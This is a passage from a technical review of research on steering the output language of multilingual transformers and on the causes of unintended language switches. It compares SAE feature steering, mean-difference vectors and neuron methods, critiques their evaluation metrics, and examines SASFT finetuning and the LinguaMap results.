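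In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed one SAE feature at one layer of Gemma 2 2B or 9B. They compared feature activations on 1,000 English sentences with those on translations into Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French, and picked the three features per layer whose activations differed most. They also used the average difference as the steering strength. They then gave the model 500 English openings, such as *Artificial intelligence is important because*, and let it write up to 50 tokens.

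When the 9B model was steered toward Chinese, a language classifier labeled 97.8% of the continuations as Chinese. The corresponding rates were 93.8% for Japanese, 88.8% for Spanish and 85.2% for French. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Chou and colleagues tried three features and report the best one. Steering in early layers had little effect. For Spanish and French, layers 29 to 36 of the model's 42 worked best.

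It is less clear how well steering preserved the meaning. The study measures the similarity between the English opening and the steered continuation, and scores any output in the wrong language as zero. The averages were between 0.40 and 0.51. Chou and colleagues compare them with 0.46, the similarity between two unsteered English continuations of the same opening, and conclude that steering can preserve meaning. The similarity between an opening and its unsteered continuation would be a better baseline, because the steering scores also compare an opening with a continuation.

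### Features that decide when to steer

The most common steering vector doesn't need a dictionary. To move a model from French to Japanese, researchers average the residual stream over text in each language and subtract:

$$v = \bar{x}_{\text{Japanese}} - \bar{x}_{\text{French}}$$

According to Deng and colleagues, adding this mean-difference vector $v$ at every token also disturbs text that isn't in French, and adding it at several layers at once makes the steering worse. They therefore use language features as a gate, adding $v$ at a token only if the top two features for French, the language the model is supposed to switch away from, are active.

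They tested this by giving a model text in one language and trying to make it continue in another. The table shows averages over the nine reported languages.

| Model | Success, ungated at one layer | Success, gated at three layers | Loss on other languages, ungated | Loss on other languages, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.9% | 88.5% | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.0% | 88.1% | 4.3 | 3.5 |
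| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 89.7% | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The success rates don't isolate the effect of the gate, because the number of layers changes too. But the gate can explain the lower loss on other languages. If the French features are inactive on Thai text, the gate stays closed and the model runs as usual.

This method uses the features only to detect French. Their decoder vectors never enter the model, so the result doesn't show whether French features promote French words. Once the model starts writing Japanese, the French features should stop activating, and the gate should close for the new tokens. The model may then stay in Japanese largely because it has just written Japanese text.

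### Features against simpler vectors

Wong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing their steering method against seven others across three models and twelve target languages. Their steering vector comes from the features that LangFIR selects. They multiply each feature's decoder vector by its average activation on target-language text, add up the results, scale the sum to length 1 and apply a strength $\alpha$.

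The prompt asks the model to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one, so the steering has to supply the language. Accuracy is the share of outputs in the intended language. BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how many words and short word sequences an output shares with a reference translation. The study multiplies accuracy by the BLEU score of the outputs that are in the right language:

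| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| LangFIR features | 15.5 | 26.6 | 23.4 |
| Mean difference | 15.3 | 23.9 | 22.2 |
| Mean difference of SAE activations | 14.7 | 23.2 | 4.7 |
| Mean difference with a feature gate | 9.0 | 10.8 | 22.6 |
| Direction that best separates the languages | 2.0 | 15.2 | 22.7 |

LangFIR has the highest average in every model, but it beats the plain mean difference by only 0.2 points in the smallest model and 1.2 in Llama. Wong and colleagues tuned each method on 20 examples in each of four languages, and LangFIR had two extra settings to tune, so leads this small are weak evidence that LangFIR is better. LangFIR also nearly failed for two languages in Llama, scoring 2.7 for Dutch and 4.5 for Vietnamese, compared with 23.7 and 19.7 for the mean difference. Wong and colleagues suggest that the quality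 of the SAE or the tuning on only four languages could explain such failures.

Separate tests measured LangFIR's accuracy on its own at about 63% in Gemma 3 1B, 70% in Gemma 3 4B and 75% in Llama. Wong and colleagues report that the plain mean difference also consistently beat more complex methods on CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for language steering.

The gate did much worse in the Gemma 3 models than in the original study. The retest applied the gate at one layer instead of three and always steered away from English. Few features are specific to English, so the gate may often have stayed closed when it should have opened.

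Steering with language neurons also requires no dictionary. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied Kojima and colleagues' neuron method to three newer models and compared it with steering single SAE features on a similar translation task. Averaged over five languages, the neuron method produced the intended language in 5% of cases in Gemma 2 2B, 25% in Gemma 2 9B and 45% in Llama-3.1-8B. The best SAE features reached 96%, 91% and 91%.

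*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes individual coordinates of the residual stream, without using neurons or a dictionary. The method averages the last layer's activations over as few as 50 sentences in the target language and finds the 400 coordinates where this average differs most from a reference. The reference is either the average for English translations of the sentences or the average from a middle layer for the same sentences. While the model runs on an English prompt, the method overwrites these coordinates at one layer with scaled target-language averages.

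The 400 coordinates make up 8% to 10% of the residual stream, and many of them are not specific to one language. In Llama 2 7B, French and Japanese share 88 coordinates, compared with about 39 expected for two random sets of 400. Still, with the middle-layer reference, this method produced the intended language in 91% of cases in Llama 2 7B and 94% in Llama-3.1-8B.

The same method did far worse in Wong and colleagues' comparison than Zhong and colleagues reported. For French in Llama-3.1-8B, Zhong and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.2% and a BLEU of 28.4, which give a product of 27.6, while Wong and colleagues measured a product of 14.0. For German, the products are 18.5 and 3.7. The test sentences only partly overlapped, and each group tuned the method differently. With gaps this large, a ranking of steering methods may depend more on the tuning than on the methods.

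### What accuracy times BLEU hides

A method that gets the model to write in the intended language 90% of the time with a BLEU of 20 scores $0.9 \times 20 = 18$, the same as one that succeeds 60% of the time with a BLEU of 30 ($0.6 \times 30 = 18$). Someone who needs every answer in French should prefer the 90% method, but the 60% method gives better translations to someone who can discard failures and try again.

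This happens in real results too. In Llama 2 7B, Zhong and colleagues compared their coordinates with Tang and colleagues' language neurons:

| Method | Accuracy | BLEU when successful | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language neurons | 72.3% | 21.8 | 15.8 |
| 400 coordinates | 91.1% | 18.3 | 16.6 |

The products are close, but the coordinates control the language better, while the neurons give better translations when they work. The BLEU scores aren't strictly comparable, because each is computed only on the sentences where that method succeeded. If the neurons fail mostly on sentences that are hard to translate, excluding those sentences raises their BLEU score.

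The product is roughly the average BLEU over all prompts if every output in the wrong language counts as zero, so a perfect Spanish translation scores the same as gibberish when the target is French. It also hides how steering strength affects accuracy and BLEU separately. In Wong and colleagues' tests, too strong a vector left accuracy fairly high while BLEU dropped sharply, because the model wrote incoherent text that the classifier still recognised as the target language. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Llama 2 7B translated *chain store* into idiomatic Chinese at a moderate strength but word for word at a higher one.

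Varying the strength of each method and comparing BLEU at the same accuracy would be more informative. A method with higher BLEU at every accuracy is better for any user.

### Choosing the layer

The studies disagree about which layers are best for steering. Chou et al. and Zwirner et al. found that steering worked far better in later layers than in early ones. Wong et al. found that accuracy was highest in early to middle layers, BLEU rose in middle to late layers, and both declined near the final layer.

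Much of this disagreement may come from how the studies set the steering strength. Zwirner and colleagues used a feature's activation difference, which tends to be larger in later layers, so their vectors were stronger there. Wong and colleagues kept the vector's length constant when they compared layers. If the residual stream grows with depth, as it does in many models, a vector of the same length has less influence in later layers. Zhong and colleagues varied layer and strength together in Llama 2 7B and found that most middle and later layers could reach above 60% accuracy, although later layers needed a higher strength.

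Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, propose a rule for choosing the layer without trying them all. For each language, they subtract the average activation on all other languages from the average on that language. They then calculate how strongly each pair of these language vectors correlates. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ are the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix for $N$ languages, layer $\ell$ gets two scores:

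$$f_\ell = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad s_\ell = 1 - f_\ell$$

The score $f_\ell$ is the share of the variation that a single axis explains. The paper calls it multilinguality and treats it as a measure of what the languages have in common, while $s_\ell$ is meant to measure how separate they are. The rule selects layers where the two scores are equal, on the theory that steering needs both shared meaning and a clear difference between languages.

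Since $s_\ell$ is $1 - f_\ell$, the two scores are equal only when $f_\ell$ is 0.5, so the rule is a threshold on one measurement rather than a balance between two. A high $f_\ell$ also doesn't necessarily mean that the languages have much in common. With only two languages, the vectors under this definition are exact opposites, with a correlation of −1 and eigenvalues of 2 and 0, yet multilinguality is 1, its highest possible value. The threshold could still pick good layers in practice, but that would not show that the proposed explanation is correct.

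The paper's other experiment tests whether a dictionary's training text matters. Al Ghussin and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 2.1 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The SAEs in each pair had the same design and settings, but one was trained on English only and the other on multilingual text. They then steered between 20 languages. Their translation prompts were written in one language while the steering pushed towards another, which is a harder test than leaving the target language unnamed. They also tested summaries of 108 English documents in five languages.

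In Gemma, the multilingual SAEs beat the English-only ones on every measure of language control and quality. In Llama, the gains were smaller and mainly in quality. The main results are differences from publicly available SAEs rather than success rates, so they can't be compared with the percentages from the other studies. They also come from the best-performing layers, so they support training on multilingual text but don't test the rule for choosing a layer.

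### Prompting and the cost to other tasks

The obvious alternative to steering is to tell the model which language to use. Zwirner and colleagues compared this with single-feature steering on the translation task. They tried the top three features in every layer and kept the one with the best results for each language. These are averages over German, Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese:

| Model | Accuracy, prompting | Accuracy, steering | BLEU, prompting | BLEU, steering |
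|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 96% | 30.9 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 91% | 34.8 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 91% | 30.7 | 14.8 |

Steering was slightly worse than prompting in language accuracy, but BLEU fell by more than half in every model. The study's summary understates this loss of output quality by describing steering as slightly worse on both measures.

Zwirner and colleagues explain that the steered translations were largely correct, but the model then wrote meaningless text after them. BLEU in this study covers the first 128 tokens of every output, including outputs in the wrong language. If 78 tokens of unrelated text follow a correct 50-token translation, only about 39% of the output can match the reference, and a BLEU of 32 would fall to about 12.5. Trailing text could therefore account for most of the loss. Scoring only the translation would show how much worse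 the steered translations are. The trailing text is still a defect, since a user would have to remove it.

Question answering gave a different result. Llama-3.1-8B was given a passage and a question in English and had to answer in German, Spanish or Chinese, with 100 questions per language. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct.

| Language | Method | In the right language | Correct, among those | Both |
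|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | Prompting | 36% | 75% | 27% |
| | Steering | 38% | 71% | 27% |
| | Both methods | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Spanish | Prompting | 29% | 62% | 18% |
| | Steering | 80% | 55% | 44% |
| | Both methods | 95% | 67% | 64% |
| Chinese | Prompting | 20% | 65% | 13% |
| | Steering | 82% | 58% | 46% |
| | Both methods | 96% | 57% | 55% |

Steering kept the model answering in Spanish and Chinese much more reliably than an instruction in the prompt did, and combining the two worked best in Spanish, Chinese and German. Among answers in the right language, correctness was 4 to 7 points lower with steering than with prompting. This difference is uncertain because prompting produced only 20 answers in Chinese, 29 in Spanish and 36 in German.

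Prompting may have worked poorly because this version of Llama is a base model, trained to continue text and not to follow instructions. The result may not apply to chat models. Chou and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B for their prompting baseline, and it wrote Chinese only 36% of the time and Spanish 79%. But their only instruction was "Please generate in" and the language's name, followed by an unfinished English sentence, and a clearer request might have worked better.

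Dividing each method's similarity score by its success rate gives the average similarity among outputs in the right language, which is about 0.74 to 0.78 for prompting and 0.46 to 0.52 for steering. Prompting may therefore preserve more of the content when it works, although a model that only translated the opening would also get a high score.

Zhong and colleagues found a much larger loss on questions whose answers are short phrases from an English passage. Llama 2 13B had a word-overlap score of 68.2 when it answered in English without steering, and 26.2 when their method steered it into another language. Damage from steering explains at most part of this loss, because the unsteered model could copy its answer from the passage, while the steered model had to translate it. Prompting the unsteered model to answer in the target language would have shown how much of the loss comes from translating.

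### What a successful switch shows

Steering tests whether adding a vector is sufficient to change a model's output language in a given setting. Even if adding a vector makes the model write French, the model may produce French through a different mechanism when it isn't steered.

Features, mean differences and overwritten coordinates can all change the output language. They may all work through the same direction, since the mean difference between activations on French and English text includes whatever the French features contribute on French text. But successful steering alone doesn't show which of them, if any, matches a unit that the model uses.

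A feature that only records the language of the preceding text could also pass the test. Models usually continue in that language, so activating the feature for French could make the model write French. The feature would then influence the output without representing the choice of output language. In a translation from French into English, it would be active on the French source even though the model should write English.

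Some evidence connects steering to normal processing. Chou and colleagues didn't need an extreme strength, because they added roughly the difference they had measured between ordinary texts in two languages. In Gemma 2 9B, steering preserved meaning much better from layer 23 and again from layer 29. On ordinary text, attention at these two layers writes strongly in the direction of the language features. One attention head in layer 29 contributed more than any other to the features for all four languages, each on text in its own language. The model therefore produces these directions itself, at about the depth where steering begins to work. As the researchers acknowledge, this is a correlation, and it doesn't show what later layers do with the signal.

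In a comparison that comes close to a control, Wong and colleagues also built vectors from every feature that was consistently active on the target language, without filtering out those active on random tokens. Accuracy in Llama was about 18 times lower than with the filtered vectors, even after they retuned the strength. Strong activity on French text is therefore not enough to make a useful vector, which has to contain the part that is specific to French.

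Their features also pass the removal test in Llama. Steering and removal together are better evidence than steering alone, although the removal test measured loss, not the output language.

### What a dictionary adds

For control alone, a dictionary adds little if the mean difference steers about as well. Wong and colleagues found that 10 sentences in the target language are enough for LangFIR. This saves text only if a suitable dictionary already exists, because training one takes far more. The mean difference needs text in two languages, but its formula doesn't require the sentences to be translations of each other.

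A dictionary is more useful for finding out why a vector works. A mean difference between French and English can mix vocabulary, punctuation, topic and language. Researchers can project activations onto it or remove it, but they can't easily tell which of these parts caused the effect. With a dictionary, they can test the parts separately. In Llama, a single LangFIR feature per language steered nearly as well as a larger set. Researchers can look up the texts that activate such a feature, check which tokens it promotes and find it in an attribution graph.

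These benefits depend on the dictionary dividing the activations correctly. In Llama, steering with the mean difference of SAE activations scored 4.7, compared with 22.2 for the same calculation on the residual stream, so using a dictionary can also make steering worse.

To measure how much of the steering effect the features explain, researchers could remove the directions of the French features from the mean-difference vector, scale the remainder to the vector's original length and steer with that. If the model no longer switched to French, the features would account for most of the vector's effect. If it still switched, the vector would contain something outside those features' directions that also changes the language.

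## Unintended language switches as a test

Steering and ablation can put a model into states it would never reach by itself, so a feature's effect in these experiments may differ from what it normally does. Unintended language switches avoid this problem because they happen without any change to the model's activations by researchers. When a model answering in English writes a Chinese word, researchers can check whether its Chinese features became more active beforehand.

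Unintended switches also help to separate detecting a language from writing it. If the text before the switch contains no Chinese, a Chinese feature whose activation rises at the switch can't be detecting earlier Chinese words. It may instead reflect the word the model is about to write.

*SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of unintended switches such as "LLMs are AI 系统 that are trained to" and "The основная concept". The Chinese word means "system" and the Russian word means "main", so both fit the context in meaning but are in the wrong language.

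### What happens before a switch

The study collected switches into Chinese from five chat models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters: two Gemma 2 models, two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B. It used almost 35,000 prompts in six languages, all of which called for an answer without Chinese. An answer counted as a switch if it contained even one Chinese character. At most a few percent of answers switched, with the highest rates in Arabic and Thai.

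Deng and colleagues used the monolinguality score from their 2025 work to choose a Chinese feature for each model. They tracked the feature's pre-activation, which can change even while the feature is off. On average, the pre-activation rose over the tokens before the switch and was higher on the last of them than on earlier ones.

The Chinese feature's value on the last token before the switch is the least informative. If the model is about to write 系统, the last layers at that position must already favour Chinese tokens, so a high value there partly reflects the coming switch. A rise two or three tokens earlier is better evidence, because the model still wrote at least one more token in the original language. But something else could cause both the rise and the switch. For instance, an answer about Chinese history might activate the Chinese feature and separately make a Chinese name more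 likely.

We also need to know how often the feature rises without a switch, which averages taken only around switches can't show. Suppose a model switches once in 50,000 tokens, and the feature spikes before 90% of switches and on 0.1% of all other tokens. About 50 spikes would then occur without a switch in every 50,000 tokens, so fewer than 2% of all spikes would come before one.

To test for a causal effect, Deng and colleagues multiplied the Chinese feature's decoder vector by a strength $\lambda$ and subtracted it from the final layer's residual stream at the token just before the switch. The larger $\lambda$ was, the fewer switches remained. As a control, they subtracted the English feature's vector in the same way. This had little effect, so the reduction doesn't come from just any disturbance of that size.

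This is still weaker evidence than it looks, because an edit in the last layer acts almost directly on the logits, as in the late substitution experiments. The edit was also unnaturally large. For the Gemma models, $\lambda$ went up to 200, while the average pre-activations around a switch were mostly between −40 and 40. Deng and colleagues think such large values are necessary because Chinese features in earlier layers also contribute.

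In an unintended switch, the token in the wrong language may often be only slightly more probable than one in the correct language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2026), which describes a filter that blocks tokens in the wrong language during generation, reports that tokens in the correct language are usually still among the top candidates. If so, a modest rise in a Chinese feature's activation could cause a switch, but so could many other small changes.

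### Training the features down

SASFT stands for "sparse autoencoder-guided supervised finetuning". Supervised finetuning trains a model further on example answers. SASFT adds a term that penalises the features of an unwanted language $L$ when they are too high on text in any other language:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_j \ne D_L}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_j}\Big[\sum_{s \in S_L} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_s(x) - \alpha_j\big)\Big]\Big]$$

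$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{training}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}}$$

Here $D_j$ is the set of residual streams from training text in language $j$, $S_L$ is the set of features for language $L$, and $f_s(x)$ is feature $s$'s pre-activation. The threshold $\alpha_j$ is that feature's average pre-activation on language $j$, estimated in advance. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra term.

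Suppose a Chinese feature averages −10 on Thai text and reaches −4 on one Thai token. The penalty is 6, even though the feature is still off. With a threshold of zero, there would be no penalty. Deng and colleagues tried a zero threshold on two models, and it usually reduced switching less. In one case, it increased switches into Russian by 58%.

They finetuned the base versions of the five models on about 110,000 or 210,000 examples, mostly in English and the language they wanted to keep out of answers in other languages. They applied the penalty to the top two features in each of the last two layers. To measure switches into Chinese, for example, they generated eight answers to each prompt in Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese. With five models, three unwanted languages and two dataset sizes, they made 30 comparisons with standard finetuning.

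| Intruding language | Comparisons where switches fell by more than 50% | Smallest fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5 of 10 | 26% | 76% |
| Russian | 10 of 10 | 56% | 94% |
| Korean | 8 of 10 | 19% | 100% |

Switches fell by more than half in 23 of 30 cases, although the paper's abstract suggests they did in all 30. Some of the percentages are based on very few answers. For Russian in Gemma 2 9B, the 79% fall was from about 14 answers with switches to about 3, out of 27,568. The 100% fall for Korean in the smaller Qwen3 model is better supported, because standard finetuning produced well over 100 switches in that case.

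Detecting language switches by script also limits what the results cover. This method is reliable for Chinese, Cyrillic and Korean characters, but it can't detect a switch from French to English.

The most useful comparison is with a token penalty, which Deng and colleagues used to train models to give lower probability to every token of the unwanted language, without using any features. SASFT had fewer switches than this method in all 30 cases. It also beat reinforcement learning with a reward for staying in the right language in 28 of 30. Acting on the features therefore seems to work better than teaching the model to avoid certain tokens. Some of the advantage could come from tuning, since the researchers describe searching for the best weight for the feature penalty but not for the token penalty.

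They didn't apply the same penalty to equally active features unrelated to language, so suppressing any strong direction in the last layers might also reduce switching.

The chosen directions do not seem to depend much on which dictionary is used. Deng and colleagues compared the top Korean feature across SAEs with different sizes and limits on the number of active features. In layers 19 to 24, the cosine similarity between any two versions was at least 0.79. The Chinese feature was less stable, with similarities as low as 0.53, though most were much higher.

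### What else the finetuning changed

The penalty applies to four features, but training can change weights throughout the model. Because the threshold is an average, the penalty also affects many tokens that are far from any switch. The model could become less likely to switch because its Chinese features no longer spike, or because training changed something else that affects both the features and the switching.

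Scores on other tasks give some idea of how widely SASFT affects the models. Deng and colleagues conclude that it maintains or even improves the models' abilities, which is fair for many scores. With the smaller Chinese dataset, Llama scored 3.1 points higher than with standard finetuning on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 4.1 points higher on a coding test. But translation scores fell in 19 of the 30 comparisons, by as much as 7.6 BLEU points for Gemma 2 9B in one Russian setting, although the average change was only about −0.6.

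Finetuning with the other methods also moved scores by several points in both directions, so much of this variation may be noise. Translation still needs closer study because it often requires a deliberate switch. A model that translates a Thai sentence into Chinese has to favour Chinese while the preceding text is still Thai. If SASFT also suppresses the rise in Chinese features at that point, the model may have more trouble starting a Chinese answer when a user wants one, which an overall translation score can't show.

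A direct test would be to restore the Chinese features in the finetuned model to the values they had before the same switches in a model with standard finetuning, and see whether the switches return. If they did, the lower values would explain much of the improvement; otherwise, the finetuning probably worked in some other way.

### Too much Chinese or too little control

*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, explains unintended switches differently. It uses neurons instead of dictionary features and describes two interacting processes. One keeps the model in the target language, and the other represents the answer's meaning in a form shared by several languages. Switches tend to happen when the second process becomes too influential and weakens the first.

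Both studies treat language and meaning as at least partly separate and reduce switches by training aimed at a small set of language units. The ICML study finetunes only a very small set of neurons, so its training has fewer ways to affect switching indirectly. In unintended switches, Deng and colleagues find too much activity in the intruding language's features, whereas the ICML study finds too little control by the target language relative to meaning.

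The success of either remedy can't settle this. Suppose the meaning features give *systems* a logit of 5 and 系统 a logit of 6, and English features add 2 to *systems*.

| Situation | *systems* | 系统 | Word with the higher logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 | 6 | *systems* |
| Chinese features add 2 | 7 | 8 | 系统 |
| Meaning features are three times as strong | 17 | 18 | 系统 |
| The same, with 2 subtracted along the Chinese direction | 17 | 16 | *systems* |

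In the last row, suppressing Chinese prevents a switch that the Chinese features didn't cause. Strengthening English by 2 would also have prevented it. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would have to measure the features of both languages before natural switches. The SASFT account predicts that the Chinese features rise, while the ICML account predicts that the target language's units lose influence relative to the meaning units, even if the Chinese features stay the same.

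Deng and colleagues also trained two models to keep the original language's features high, but this was less effective than suppressing the intruding language. The rate of switches from Arabic into Chinese fell from 1.04% to 0.26% in the smaller Qwen3 model but rose from 1.14% to 1.31% in Gemma 2 2B. If each of the 1,146 Arabic prompts ran once, that rise is only two answers, so this is weak evidence against the ICML account.

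*Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* applies cross-layer transcoders to the same problem. It selects language features by how strongly they activate, how often they activate, or how a language model describes them. Editing the features chosen by any of these methods changed the output language in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and selecting by frequency worked best overall. The tests used two new benchmarks covering seven languages, so they give much stronger evidence than the earlier edits to single prompts that CLT features can control the output language in general. But these edits were again deliberate, so they don't show that the same features cause natural switches.

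### Right answer, wrong language

A language switch is better evidence about language control when the answer is otherwise correct. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures language and correctness separately. The paper uses "language consistency bottleneck" for a correct answer in the wrong language. It uses "multilingual transfer bottleneck" for a wrong answer in the right language when the model can probably answer the same question in another language, such as English.

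Their results on MMLU include a clear example of each pattern:

| Model and prompt | In the target language | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, English instruction and a question in the target language | 8.35% | 60.50% |
| BLOOM 7.1B, everything in the target language | 67.98% | 15.83% |

Of Qwen's answers, 60.50% were correct and 8.35% were in the target language, so at least $60.50 - 8.35 = 52.15\%$ were correct but in the wrong language. Of the answers from BLOOM, an older multilingual model, 67.98% were in the target language and 15.83% were correct, so at least $67.98 - 15.83 = 52.15\%$ were in the target language but incorrect. The two differences are equal by coincidence.

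Both examples are somewhat ambiguous. When the instruction is in English, answering in English is reasonable, so Qwen's English answers may not reflect a loss of language control. BLOOM scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it probably could not do the task at all.

The SASFT measure records only whether the unwanted script appears, so a fluent answer can pass even if it is wrong, while one Chinese word is enough to fail an otherwise perfect answer. Judging whether each stray word has the right meaning would show how many switches are failures of language choice alone.

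To find the layers responsible, Tamo and colleagues also converted the residual stream at each layer into word predictions. In Qwen3-32B, English dominated until about layer 55 of 64, after which the target language became more likely, except when the prompt mixed languages. Nie, Schmid and Schuetze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, likewise trace unwanted switches to failed transitions in the final layers. Models that default to English may therefore fail because they never complete the change to the target language, which is a different problem from a Chinese word appearing in an otherwise English answer.

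Tamo and colleagues then finetuned only Qwen's last two layers. On MMLU questions with English instructions, answers in the target language rose from 8% to 99.6%, and accuracy rose from 60.5% to 74.4%. As a control, they finetuned randomly chosen layers. This raised the share of answers in the target language to 98.3%, but accuracy fell to 1.7%. Training the last layers was therefore not necessary to change the language on this test, but it was much better at doing so without losing accuracy.

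On other tests, finetuning the random layers also gave much worse results on language, and such a broken model is a poor control. Finetuning a block of neighbouring middle layers, with settings that keep accuracy intact, would be a fairer comparison. Tamo and colleagues checked that the middle layers still represented different languages similarly after finetuning the last two layers. But those middle layers were frozen and come before the finetuned ones, so they would compute the same thing as before on the same text.
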